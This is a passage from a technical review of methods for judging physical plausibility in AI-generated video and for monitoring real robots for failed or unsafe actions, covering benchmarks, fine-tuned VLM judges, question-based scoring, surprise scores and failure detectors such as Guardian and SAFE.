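where θ is the angle of the slope and μ is the coefficient of friction. Mass doesn't appear in the formula, so the blocks should arrive together. If one arrives clearly later, the video breaks the law, even though either block alone would look fine.

The researchers simulated the violations instead of collecting them from video generators, which meant a VLM couldn't identify the bad videos by their generated look. They asked four VLMs to pass or fail each video.

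| Model | Friction | Gravity | Spring | Rolling cylinders | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.0% | 64.4% | 89.5% | 46.5% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.8% | 48.9% | 84.3% | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| Qwen, 4B | 64.2% | 58.0% | 53.5% | 42.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen, 32B | 46.7% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 50.0% |

Both Gemini models did well on springs, where a single frame can show whether the heavier of two blocks stretches its spring further, as it should. The other tests in the table require comparing times. Software that tracks the objects can make these comparisons, since real recordings score between 0.88 and 1.00 out of 1 on the benchmark's automatic measure of each relationship. The videos therefore contain the necessary information, at least for a program designed to measure it.

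*Principia* attributes the low scores to the models' architecture because the larger model in each family did worse, but the data don't establish this. If half the videos contain a violation, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so it has the same limitation as J. A model that passed every video would score 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 48% and 54% on six of the eight tests. It may have been unable to compare the motions, or it may have given nearly every video the same verdict. Separate results for the correct and incorrect videos would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only the combined accuracy.

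Some of the errors could also be mistakes about physics. The friction prompt asks the model to check how two blocks slide and mentions that they are made of the same material, but it doesn't state that weight shouldn't affect their speed. A model that predicts heavier blocks will slide faster would mark the correct video as wrong, even if it measured the times accurately. Many people would predict the same thing, and the benchmark reports no human scores for comparison.

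### Current models

The best current models are clearly more sensitive than those of 2025. On RP-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.92 on each kind of robot-video error. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested other current models on a wider range of real and generated video.

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
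| Explain a violation and how to correct it | 87% | 88% | 76% | 63% |
| Identify every physical principle the video breaks (F1) | 51.6% | 44.5% | 40.9% | 41.3% |
| Choose the more plausible of two videos | 57% | 54% | 53% | 50% |
| Rate plausibility from 1 to 5 (rank correlation with the reference ratings) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Locate a violation in time (overlap) | 54.9% | 53.0% | 45.3% | 48.8% |

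Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol do very well on the first task, which the benchmark calls critique. But every critique video contains a violation, so the model only has to choose the best explanation from a list, without first deciding whether anything is wrong. The question already provides the most important information, like the hint in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

The models did much worse when they had to decide which principles a video broke. The answer could include several principles, and GPT-6 Sol identified exactly the right set for only 20.5% of the videos, compared with 15.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. A judge of unlabelled clips has to make decisions like these, so the scores of 87% and 88% on critique are weak evidence of how many violations either model would report.

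Accuracy on the comparison task depends on a judge's threshold as well as its sensitivity, because some pairs contain two real videos, for which the right answer is that they are equally plausible. Peng and colleagues found that models tended to choose one anyway. To call two videos equal, a judge needs a threshold for how large a difference must be before it counts. If every pair had one violating and one clean video and the judge had to choose between them, its threshold wouldn't matter, its accuracy would equal its AUROC, and 57% and 54% would show very poor sensitivity.

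Peng and colleagues don't state the chance score. Random guessing among the three possible answers (first, second or equal) would be right about a third of the time, so both models probably do better than chance. With only 100 comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The differences between the two models' scores, 57% and 54%, and the 59% scored by the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B are therefore too small to show which model is better.

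Many of the comparisons are also hard. When both videos are generated, they show similar scenes, and most pairs differ by no more than two points on the five-point scale. The models did best at choosing between a real video and a generated one. They may detect serious violations but still be poor at deciding which of two flawed videos is worse. That weakness would matter a lot to a developer who generates eight candidates for one prompt and wants to keep the best.

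On the scale from 1 to 5, newer models' ratings agree more closely with the reference ratings. The rank correlation rose from 0.33 with GPT-5.2 to 0.61 with GPT-6 Sol, and from 0.45 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.57 with Claude Opus 5.5. These correlations cover 200 videos, including real ones, which automatically have a reference rating of 5. A model can therefore gain some of its correlation by telling real footage from generated footage.

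The timing score is the overlap between the model's answer and the annotated interval, divided by the total time the two cover together. If a violation lasts from second 2 to second 4 and the model answers 2.6 to 4.6, they share 1.4 seconds out of 2.6, or 54%. The two best models averaged about this much. But Qwen3-VL 8B reached 48.8% even though its plausibility ratings had almost no relation to the reference. A model can probably get a fair score on short clips by naming a long interval in the middle.

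### When most scores are the same

Peng and colleagues also found that several models gave most videos the same rating, a pattern they call score collapse. Qwen3-VL 8B and Kimi K2.5 gave the top rating to a disproportionate share of both real and generated videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended towards the lowest rating and therefore did badly on real footage.

This makes it hard to call a model lenient or strict in general. Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted most flawed videos when Zhang and colleagues asked for a label, whereas its successor gave many good videos the lowest score when asked for a number. The models and videos differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the form of the answer evidently matters. A threshold that works for one model and question may not work for another.

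Collapse also hides a judge's sensitivity to violations. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to 90% of clean videos and 80% of violating ones, and a 4 to the rest. If we pair a random clean video with a random violating one, both get a 5 in 72% of cases. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is only 0.55. The judge may still have been less certain about the violating videos when it wrote "5". A developer with access to the model's probabilities can use them as a finer score, as *PhysicsLENS* did for ten VLMs. Even a slight difference in certainty may be enough to separate many of the violating videos from the clean ones.

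### Good rankings and bad flags

A judge whose scores are too generous can still rank generators correctly. *WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, although this part of the benchmark measures whether a scene matches its prompt, not whether it obeys physics. GPT-5.4 judged interactive world models by rating items such as lighting, layout and the colour of objects in 18 frames from each video. Three people rated 126 of the videos on the same items without knowing which system had made them. The reference videos came from Unity, a game engine.

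| Source of the videos | GPT-5.4 | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity reference | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.013 |
| LingBot-World | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.047 |
| Project Genie | 0.890 | 0.780 | 0.110 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.778 | 0.522 | 0.256 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.505 | 0.227 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.90. They differ only in the order of LingBot-World and Project Genie, which GPT-5.4 scored almost equally. With five entries, a random ranking would match at least this well about 4% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

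GPT-5.4's scores are too high, and the error is largest for the worst systems. If a developer accepted every source with an average score above 0.7, GPT-5.4's averages would let all five through, while the human averages would exclude HY-WorldPlay and Matrix-Game 3.0. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't solve this, because GPT-5.4 overrates Unity by 0.013 and HY-WorldPlay by 0.256. The developer would need human ratings from across the whole range to work out what each score means. Even then, the correlation of 0.90 is for averages over many videos and doesn't show how often GPT-5.4 is right about a single video.

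A second test in the same benchmark does concern physics. A ball rolls, hits something and starts a row of dominoes falling, and a VLM answers questions about each stage. The VLM found the whole chain of events intact in 13 of 15 Unity videos but only 3 of 15 from Project Genie. That difference is much too large to be chance, so the VLM is good enough to show that Project Genie has a problem. But Unity simulated the physics in all 15 of its videos, so its two failures were presumably false alarms by the VLM or the tracking software. Hu and colleagues also found that the VLM disagreed with human reviewers 11.6% of the time. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between 13 and 3, but they would matter to someone deciding whether to discard a particular clip.

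For single clips, the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a judge's probabilities are accurate, the developer should flag a clip when

probability of a violation > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

Someone who considers a published error four times as bad as a discarded good clip should flag every clip with more than a 20% probability of containing a violation, or more than 80% if they consider the discarded clip four times as bad. VLMs' stated probabilities are rarely accurate enough to use this way, so a developer has to label a sample of clips, count the missed violations and wrongly flagged clips at several thresholds, and choose the threshold with the least total harm, weighting each mistake by how bad it is. The sample should come from the generator being checked, and the developer should repeat the process whenever the judge,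 the prompt or the generator changes.

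## Judges that are trained, or that score surprise

Researchers have tried to make judges more sensitive by training VLMs on examples of violations, splitting the verdict into small factual questions, or measuring, without using language, how far a video departs from a vision model's predictions.

### Training a VLM on violations

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Most VLMs encode each frame separately, which loses the connection between a ball in one frame and the same ball in the next. *TRAVL* adds that connection before fine-tuning:

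1. The VLM's image encoder turns each frame into patches (729 per frame in one version).
2. Within each frame, every patch takes in information from the others, which can help reveal a duplicated or misshapen object. This operation is called attention.
3. A tracking program, CoTracker, follows points through the video. Each patch then takes in information from other frames, but only from patches on the same track.
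4. A connecting layer passes the result to the language model.

Training changes only the two attention steps and the connecting layer. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, meaning that their weights don't change. For patch i, step 3 calculates

y_i = Σ_j softmax(q_i · k_j / √d) v_j

where j covers only the patches on the same track as i. The product q_i · k_j measures how relevant patch j is to patch i, softmax turns these measurements into weights that add up to 1, v_j is the information from patch j, and d is the length of the vectors. If a ball turns into a cube, the patches before and after the change can be on one track, so the model can compare them directly. But these links span at most 16 of the 64 frames, so they can't connect an object with itself after a long absence.

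The training set has 3,482 videos, 1,521 of them with violations. The test, ImplausiBench, has 150 real videos and 150 generated from the same opening frames. Each generated video has a clear violation. The table shows how well the VLM LLaVA-NeXT classified the videos as plausible or implausible.

| Version of LLaVA-NeXT | Implausible videos flagged | Real videos accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 98.7% | 8.7% |
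| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.3% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| With attention along tracks only | 82.7% | 52.0% | 34.7% |
| With attention within frames only | 84.7% | 53.3% | 38.0% |
| TRAVL (both) | 84.0% | 57.3% | 41.3% |

Training mostly changed the threshold. By the bell-curve formulas, ordinary fine-tuning lowered it from 2.2 to −0.1 but left sensitivity roughly the same (d′ was 0.94 before and 0.85 after). The extra attention steps raised d′ to 1.18, but this gain is modest, and 300 videos are fairly weak evidence for it. TRAVL also rejects 43% of real videos, so using it as a filter would discard many good ones.

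Its explanations are less reliable than its verdicts. It flagged 84.0% of the implausible videos, but people judged its description correct for only 52.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, correctly described 41.3% of the implausible videos and all of the real ones.

### Learning from human ratings

A judge can also learn to predict the scores that people give. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, did this for world models that stand in for real robots when developers test a policy. People compared each simulated run with the real one and scored it from 0 to 3:

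- 3: the right outcome, with realistic video
- 2: the right outcome, with distorted objects or faulty physics
- 1: the wrong outcome, in a stable video
- 0: the wrong outcome, in a video that falls apart

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to predict this score and give reasons. Each reply contains one score and many words of explanation, so ordinary training would mostly have taught the model to imitate the explanations. To prevent this, the researchers gave the score a weight of 8 in the training loss and gave the explanatory words weights as low as 0.05.

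The evaluator gave the same score as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one level on 99.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.757. Training probably helped a lot, because when the researchers only prompted a Qwen3-VL model to rate contact, force and friction, its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with human scores across the competing world models.

However, these figures are weak evidence that a judge can assess physics. Scores of 3 and 2 share the same outcome, as do 1 and 0, so a judge that always got the outcome right but ignored the physics would never be more than one level off. The published error figures also imply that the scores had a standard deviation of only about half a level. A judge that always gave the most common score would therefore match the human scores on at least roughly half of the videos.

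In *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026), people rated each video's physics separately from whether it followed its instruction, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For the 12,351 training videos, three commercial VLMs drafted the scores and people corrected them. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the scores and written reasons, then trained it further by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for matching the human score exactly and 0 otherwise. The table shows how well the resulting judge, RoboJudge-9B, and several others matched people's physics ratings on 800 test videos.

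| Judge | Correlation with people | Same score as people | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 0.379 | 22.3% | 3.01 |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.645 | 43.4% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 24.5% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 33.4% | 1.36 |
| PhyJudge-9B | 0.417 | 31.4% | 1.43 |

RoboJudge-9B's main advantage over Gemini is that its scores are much closer to people's. The two models' correlations with people's scores are similar. A developer could correct most of Gemini's error without training a model. The figures in the table imply that the best straight-line rescaling of Gemini's scores would reduce its error from 1.95 to 0.87 or less. However, RoboJudge-9B is much better at ranking videos than the model it was trained from.

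### Generators outside the training data

Some of that improvement may come from the judges recognizing which generator made a video. All ten generators in RoboJudge's test also supplied training videos, although from different scenes, so the judge could have learned which generators people tend to rate badly. TRAVL's training and test sets both include videos from Pika, Runway and Kling. The agreement figures for GigaWorld-1's evaluator combine all the videos, so they don't show how well it would judge videos from an unfamiliar world model.

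Tests on other benchmarks suggest that some of the gains from RoboJudge's training carry over. Training raised its correlation with people's physics ratings on VideoPhy-2 from 0.18 to 0.35. On Physion-Eval, training raised J from 0.056 to 0.093, still far below the 0.25 or more that untrained viewers achieved in the original study. RoboJudge also trailed Gemini 4 Argon throughout RP-Bench.

Judges trained on general video do badly on robot video. VideoPhy-2's judge had a correlation of only 0.15 with human judgments on RoboJudge's test. Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 for WorldModelBench's judge on RP-Bench. A developer who changes generators or subject matter should therefore expect a trained judge to perform worse.

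### Splitting the verdict into questions

Naming specific errors helped many of the VLMs in the PhysicsLENS tests. Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhyMetric*, go further and write separate questions for each of 1,115 scenes. For a knife slicing a tomato, the process works like this:

1. The scene comes with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato separates after the cut. Half of the expected answers are "no".
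2. A language model writes a short physical brief from the scene description, without the video. It gives the relevant law, the expected order of events and likely errors, such as floating pieces.
3. Software chooses frames for each question. If the cut happens halfway through a reference clip, the judge receives frames from halfway through the generated one.
4. A VLM answers from the frames and the brief. The video's score is the share of answers that match the expected ones.

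Step 3 can fail if the generated knife arrives late, because the judge will then receive frames from before the cut.

The paper's main evidence for asking specific questions is that replacing them all with "Is this video physically plausible?" lowered the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, from 72.8% to 48.1%. But the benchmark's design nearly guarantees a score near 50%, because a judge that gives the same answer to the same question eight times will match about half of a balanced set of expected answers, however well it understands the video.

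Agreement with people is a better test, and on that test the advantage of specific questions is uncertain. Without the brief, specific questions gave Qwen3.5-9B a correlation of 0.165 with human scores, compared with 0.192 for the general question. For GPT-5.4, the correlations were 0.216 with specific questions and 0.121 with the general question.

Calling these scores accuracy is also misleading, because the expected answers describe what should happen in the scene, which may differ from what the generated video shows. If the tomato stays whole, a judge that correctly answers "no" when asked whether it separates lowers the score, as it should. A judge that ignored the video and answered from general knowledge would score nearly 100%. Adding the brief raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by about two points, which could mean that it interpreted the frames better or that it relied more on the expected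 story.

Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, arrange the questions so that later ones depend on earlier ones. A VLM writes them from the prompt. In one example, mechanical grabbers drop a tennis ball and a block onto two pillows:

- Object: are there two pillows?
- Action: does one grabber release the ball?
- Physics: do the pillows visibly compress on impact?

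If the answer to a question is "no", the software also marks every question that depends on it "no". This prevents a VLM from describing the impact of a ball that was never dropped. But a video can then get a low physics score because the event never happened, a case Chen and colleagues' annotators would have recorded as "not shown".

VLMs are much better at writing these questions than at answering them. GPT-5.5's questions had a precision of 92.0% and a recall of 99.6% when compared with questions written by people. When it answered questions about 30 videos, it agreed with people on 88.4% of those about objects but only 64.6% of those about physics. In one video, smoke shot sideways from burning paper, but the VLM described it as rising with a slight drift, apparently reporting what smoke usually does.

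When GPT-5.5 answered the questions, the overall score correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a single score from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When people answered them, the correlation reached 0.80. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from how the VLM reads the video, and better questions alone won't remove it.

### When one model writes and answers

Using one model to both write and answer the questions risks circularity. If the model doesn't anticipate an error, it won't write a question about it and would probably miss it anyway. The question's wording can also suggest the answer. Results from both papers are somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.5 answered Gemini's questions slightly better than Gemini did. In PhyMetric, GPT-5.4 agreed most with people when a different model, Mistral-7B, had written the brief. Neither result addresses errors that no model would write a question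 about. Pothiraj and colleagues' questions cover only what the prompt implies, so if a hand passes through a table that the prompt doesn't mention, no question will detect it.

The problem gets worse when a developer uses the answers to improve the video. Pothiraj and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite prompts after failed questions, then regenerated the videos and scored them with the same questions. The average score rose by nearly 15% in one round and reached 81.9% in two. Scores from a separate judge rose only slightly in each round. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from videos that satisfy the questions without being more plausible overall.

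### Surprise as a score

V-JEPA's prediction error picked out almost every impossible video in the first IntPhys, without any questions. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, use its successor, V-JEPA 2, to choose between generated videos. Their method, WMReward, slides a short window along the video. At each position k, it compares V-JEPA 2's predicted encoding of the later frames, ẑ_k, with the real one, z_k:

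surprise = average over k of [1 − cos(ẑ_k, z_k)]

The cosine is 1 when the two encodings point in the same direction, so a perfect prediction gives a surprise of 0. The video with the lowest surprise gets the highest reward.

In one set-up, V-JEPA 2 receives eight frames and predicts the next eight, at 16 frames a second. If the window moves eight frames at a time, a five-second clip has nine positions. Suppose surprise is 0.10 at eight of them and 0.40 at the one with a violation. The average is 0.13, so a serious but brief error hardly changes the score. The half-second of earlier video is also shorter than most periods when an object is hidden.

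Yuan and colleagues generated 16 candidate videos for each Physics-IQ scene and kept the one with the least surprise. For comparison, they separately selected the candidate that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the highest probability of being plausible. Physics-IQ scores are on the original scale.

| Generator and input | No selection | Chosen by Qwen3-VL-8B | Chosen by WMReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, one image | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
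| Wan2.2, one image | 38.3 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| MAGI-1, one image | 29.8 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| MAGI-1, three seconds of video | 55.2 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

The VLM did little better than chance, but it was a small model answering a general question, so the result doesn't show that surprise would beat a current commercial VLM. People noticed less of a difference than the scores suggest. They compared MAGI-1's ordinary continuations with ones both guided and selected using WMReward, and preferred the WMReward versions for physics in 54.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

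### The shape of a video's path

Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, do without a video model. They use four image encoders that learned only from still pictures. Each encoder turns frame t into one vector, z_t, so the whole video becomes a path through a space with many dimensions. The step between two frames is v_t = z_{t+1} − z_t, and the angle between one step and the next is

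θ_t = arccos[(v_t · v_{t+1}) / (|v_t| |v_{t+1}|)]

GeoPhys is based on the idea that ordinary motion produces a smooth path and a violation produces a kink. For example, a two-dimensional path through (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1) goes straight at the second point and turns 90° at the third. GeoPhys measures the average turn, how much the turns and step lengths vary, how sharply the steps change, and how badly a simple linear formula predicts the next point.

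On matched pairs from IntPhys 2, the four encoders picked the impossible video 58.8% to 61.7% of the time, slightly better than V-JEPA 2 or any VLM in the benchmark's original tests. GeoPhys reached 93.3%, close to human accuracy, when it followed whichever encoder was most confident.

That last figure calls for caution. If the four encoders made independent errors, at least one would be right on about 98% of pairs. A rule that picks the most confident encoder could then reach 93% only if that encoder were nearly always right. When GeoPhys scored individual videos on a common scale, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.61 for single encoders and 0.82 for the combination. Some single-encoder results also benefit from using the layer that worked best on IntPhys 2. For DINOv3, the layer selected on another benchmark scored 58.9%, while the reported layer scored 60.5%.

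GeoPhys also raised MAGI-1's Physics-IQ score from 50.0 to 64.5 by choosing among 16 continuations. WMReward reached 62.3 and Qwen3-VL about 55. A selector that always picked the best candidate would have reached 72.9.

One of GeoPhys's measurements probably follows the number of visible objects. In one experiment, as in IntPhys, either one object goes behind a screen and two come out, or two go in and one comes out. The measurement rose in the first case and fell in the second, as did recorded brain activity. While the objects were hidden, however, the brain signal stayed high and the GeoPhys measurement dropped to almost zero.

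### Surprising and impossible

Unlikely but physically possible events, such as a balloon bursting or a lamp suddenly going out, can produce a large prediction error. Some physical violations are easy to predict and produce almost no surprise, such as an overhanging block that should fall but stays put. More generally, these scores can favour videos in which little happens. Internò and colleagues found that the amount of motion fell as the Physics-IQ score rose, although this may partly reflect the removal of spurious movement.

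GeoPhys also gives a video essentially the same score when it is played backwards, because the reversed video follows the same path. A cup that reassembles itself from fragments therefore scores about the same as one that breaks. Yuan and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 captures only limited information about weight and friction. WMReward's score also doesn't depend on the prompt. When WMReward was used to select text-to-video clips from MAGI-1, the share that an automatic judge rated as following their prompts fell from 54.4% to 45.3%.

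These problems matter less when all the candidates show the same scene. If the prompt asks for a bursting balloon, every candidate that follows it contains the burst. The burst adds a similar amount of surprise to each, so the remaining differences can still reveal a violation. A single threshold for unrelated clips lacks this advantage, because their events can add different amounts of surprise.

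### Choosing a method

| | Fine-tuned VLM | Yes-or-no questions | Surprise or path geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correlation of 0.65 with people on robot physics | Correlation of 0.48 with people on overall quality | Physics-IQ gains of 4 to 15 points from choosing among 16 candidates |
| Explanation | Written reasons, which may be wrong | Shows which check failed | None |
| Cost | Thousands of human labels, then one model call per video | Eight to about 30 model calls per video | 1 to 1.5 seconds per video |
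| Transfer | Weak on new kinds of video | Needs no new training, but needs a scene description | Needs no new labels, but scores from different scenes are hard to compare |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. VideoPhy-2 allows a rough comparison of the first two. On that benchmark, RoboJudge-9B's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's physics ratings. On a sample of 100 VideoPhy-2 videos, Pothiraj and colleagues' questions had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for the benchmark's own trained judge.

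Pothiraj and colleagues' method uses about 15 questions per video and two model calls per question, so scoring 16 candidates could take 480 calls. WMReward would need about 24 seconds on one data-centre chip. A developer could use surprise scores to pick one or two candidates and then ask detailed questions about those, which would also help check whether the chosen clip followed its prompt. For contact and penetration, combining a VLM with geometric measurements, as RoboProbe does, has stronger support on robot video than any method in the table.

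## Impossible events and unsafe events on real robots

A real robot can't do anything physically impossible, so its monitor has to find events that are possible but unwanted. Such an event may be unsafe, or it may be a failure to follow an instruction.

### A knife, a hand and a cup

Suppose a robot arm is clearing a kitchen table while someone sits beside it.

| Clip | Kind of event | What the overseer has to recognize | Sensible response |
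|---|---|---|---|
| A knife passes through the person's hand and leaves no mark | Impossible | Two solids in the same space | Discard the clip |
| The knife is 20 centimetres from the hand and moving towards it | Unsafe | Where the knife is going, and that knives cut | Stop the arm at once |
| The cup slips out of the gripper and lands on the table | Failed | The cup isn't where the instruction wanted it | Try again or call someone |

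Only the first clip breaks a law of physics. A judge would be right to rate the second one perfectly plausible, even if the knife went on to cut the hand.

Unsafe events and failures overlap, but a monitor for one can miss the other. A robot that sweeps a knife past someone's fingers and then puts it in the drawer has acted unsafely but succeeded at its task. A gripper that closes on empty air has failed without harming anyone. Dropping a glass cup may be both a failure and unsafe.

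When real footage seems to show a knife going through a hand, the knife has almost certainly passed in front of it. An overseer built for generated video can still report penetration, as RoboProbe did on 10.0% of the real recordings in RP-Bench.

Some of the abilities a judge needs are also useful to a monitor. A monitor needs object permanence, because a hand that reaches behind a cereal box is still there. It also has to predict motion, even more than a judge does. Recognizing a grasp is easier for a monitor, because a real cup that rises with the gripper can't be rising by itself.

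To detect unsafe events, however, the monitor needs to know what causes harm, for example that plastic melts on a hot stove, and what the robot was instructed to do. Knowing what is impossible doesn't help with this. The monitor's alarm threshold also has to suit a robot that rarely goes wrong, because a threshold chosen on generated clips, where violations are common, would produce far too many alarms.

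### Learning from damaged successes

Most robot datasets contain successful demonstrations and few failures. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) therefore made failures out of successes to train a monitor. In simulation, they changed one step of a successful run so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object, took the wrong one or put the object in the wrong place. They couldn't rerun the real recordings, so they kept the pictures and changed the instruction, or replaced the last picture with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. They also added errors to written plans, for example by deleting a step. The dataset has over 36,000 examples, split about evenly between successes and failures.

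The team fine-tuned the VLM InternVL3-8B on these examples. To check a step, Guardian receives the instruction and the pictures each camera took before and after the robot acted. It writes a description and an analysis, then outputs success or failure. To check a plan, it needs only the plan and one picture of the scene. The table shows accuracy on three sets of real recordings that the team kept out of training.

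| Model | RoboFail, steps | RoboFail, plans | UR5-Fail, steps | UR5-Fail, plans | RoboVQA, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 86% | 70% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 80% | 67% | 77% | 85% | 79% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, trained on the same data | 82% | 70% | 65% | 83% | 77% |

Guardian is ahead or tied everywhere, but its leads are often small. RoboFail has only 30 plans, so Guardian's lead over GPT-4o there is a single plan. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current commercial model might match Guardian without special training.

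Guardian caught 76% of failed steps and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones across four test sets, two of which were built the same way as its training data. It caught 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong position or state. An annotator traced Guardian's mistakes on the real recordings and found that 68% to 93% of them, depending on the test set, began with a wrong description of the pictures, while the reasoning that followed was usually sound.

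Pacaud and colleagues also let monitors trigger retries on a real arm. In half of the runs, someone moved an object or swapped it for a wrong one while the robot was working.

| Monitor | Successes in 60 normal runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B, no special training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained model helped when something had gone wrong but made results worse when nothing had, probably because its false alarms interrupted good runs. Some of Guardian's advantage over having no monitor comes from being allowed up to three retries.

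Guardian compares the scene before a step with the scene after it, so it could detect the dropped cup but would miss a knife that passed close to a hand during the step.

### Doing the wrong thing competently

A robot can also carry out the wrong task well, for example by turning a pink block to the right when told to turn it left. To train a detector for such cases, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (*I-FailSense*, 2025) paired videos of successful runs with instructions for a different task of the same type. They fine-tuned a VLM with 3 billion parameters on these pairs, then attached three small classifiers to different layers of its language model. The verdict is a vote in which each classifier counts once and the VLM's answer counts twice.

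I-FailSense was right 90.6% of the time on new videos from the simulator used in training. It also flagged 89% of 400 failures from a different simulator. Most of these were errors in controlling the arm or gripper, such as missed grasps and wrong rotations, which its training had not included. This second test contained only failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

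Results on real footage suggest that this matters. The test had 276 videos from two cameras, half of them with the right instruction and half with a wrong one. (The last two columns follow from the published precision and recall, which treat successes as the positive class.)

| Model | Accuracy | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense, trained only in simulation | 62.0% | 92% | 68% |
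| I-FailSense, classifiers trained on real footage | 74.3% | 79% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B, no special training | 75.4% | 91% | 40% |

On unfamiliar footage, the version trained in simulation classified most videos as failures, including two thirds of the successful ones. The same tendency could account for much of its 89% score on the other simulator. Training on real footage removed most of the bias, but even then Grislain and colleagues' model only matched a larger one with no special training. When Pacaud and colleagues tested the released I-FailSense on steps from their three benchmarks, its accuracy was between 43% and 53%. A developer should therefore test a failure detector on the robot and cameras it will be used with.

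### Reading the policy instead of the video

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a VLA's internal features instead of the video. These features are the numbers in the model's last layer, just before they become an action. When a VLA was failing, its features fell in much the same region whatever the task, so a very small network can learn to recognize failure from them.

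At each moment, the network g turns the features e into a number, and a function σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. The monitor adds these up over the run:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

If the network gives 0.1 for ten moments and then 0.9 for five, the score climbs slowly to 1 and then quickly to 5.5. A single odd moment hardly changes the score. To train the network, the researchers only had to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong.

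They set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of successful runs to set a limit for each moment, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs, say 5%, will cross it at any point. None of the VLM monitors offers such a guarantee on false alarms, but it holds only if new successful runs resemble those used to set the limit, which they may not on a new task.

One version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones, across four simulated set-ups. The best of the other methods reached 0.74 on new tasks. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision, compared with 4.3 seconds for Guardian and 0.68 seconds for a version of Guardian that skips the written reasoning.

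SAFE needs access to the policy's internals and examples of its failures, whereas a VLM can monitor any robot that has a camera. SAFE also depends on what the policy detects. If a hand enters the knife's path and the policy doesn't detect it, the policy's features may look just like those of a successful run. An independent camera and model might still detect the hand.

### Warning before an unsafe event

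The monitors above look for failures, whereas *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs can warn of danger. It uses recordings of three mobile robots, none of which was handling objects: one moving among people indoors (HuRoN), one avoiding obstacles indoors (PAL Robotics' TIAGo) and one in outdoor crowds (CrowdBot).

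Each of the 34,912 frames has one of three labels, based mainly on the robot's distance from obstacles. For TIAGo, "unsafe" means an obstacle is within 35 centimetres, "potentially unsafe" means the nearest one is between 35 and 80 centimetres away, and "safe" means there is none within 80 centimetres. The limits for the other two robots are somewhat larger, and for HuRoN a bump also counts as unsafe. Three open VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) received the last 2 to 32 images and chose a label. In half of the tests, they also received readings of the robot's motion and its distance from obstacles.

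Qwen with images alone had the best accuracy, 73.4%. Always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%, the share of frames that are safe. No model in any configuration recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419.

Poor visual perception can't fully explain this, because the models did no better on unsafe frames when the prompt included the distance to the nearest obstacle. They may have required more evidence than a distance before using the strongest label, "unsafe". The prompt defined "unsafe" as contact, extreme proximity or an unavoidable collision, but gave no distance thresholds. Calling a pedestrian 55 centimetres away "potentially unsafe" would therefore have been wrong according to the labels but not unreasonable.

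Farooq and colleagues therefore also counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning and asked whether it came in time. The robot needs at least

T_required = T_reaction + v/a + T_margin

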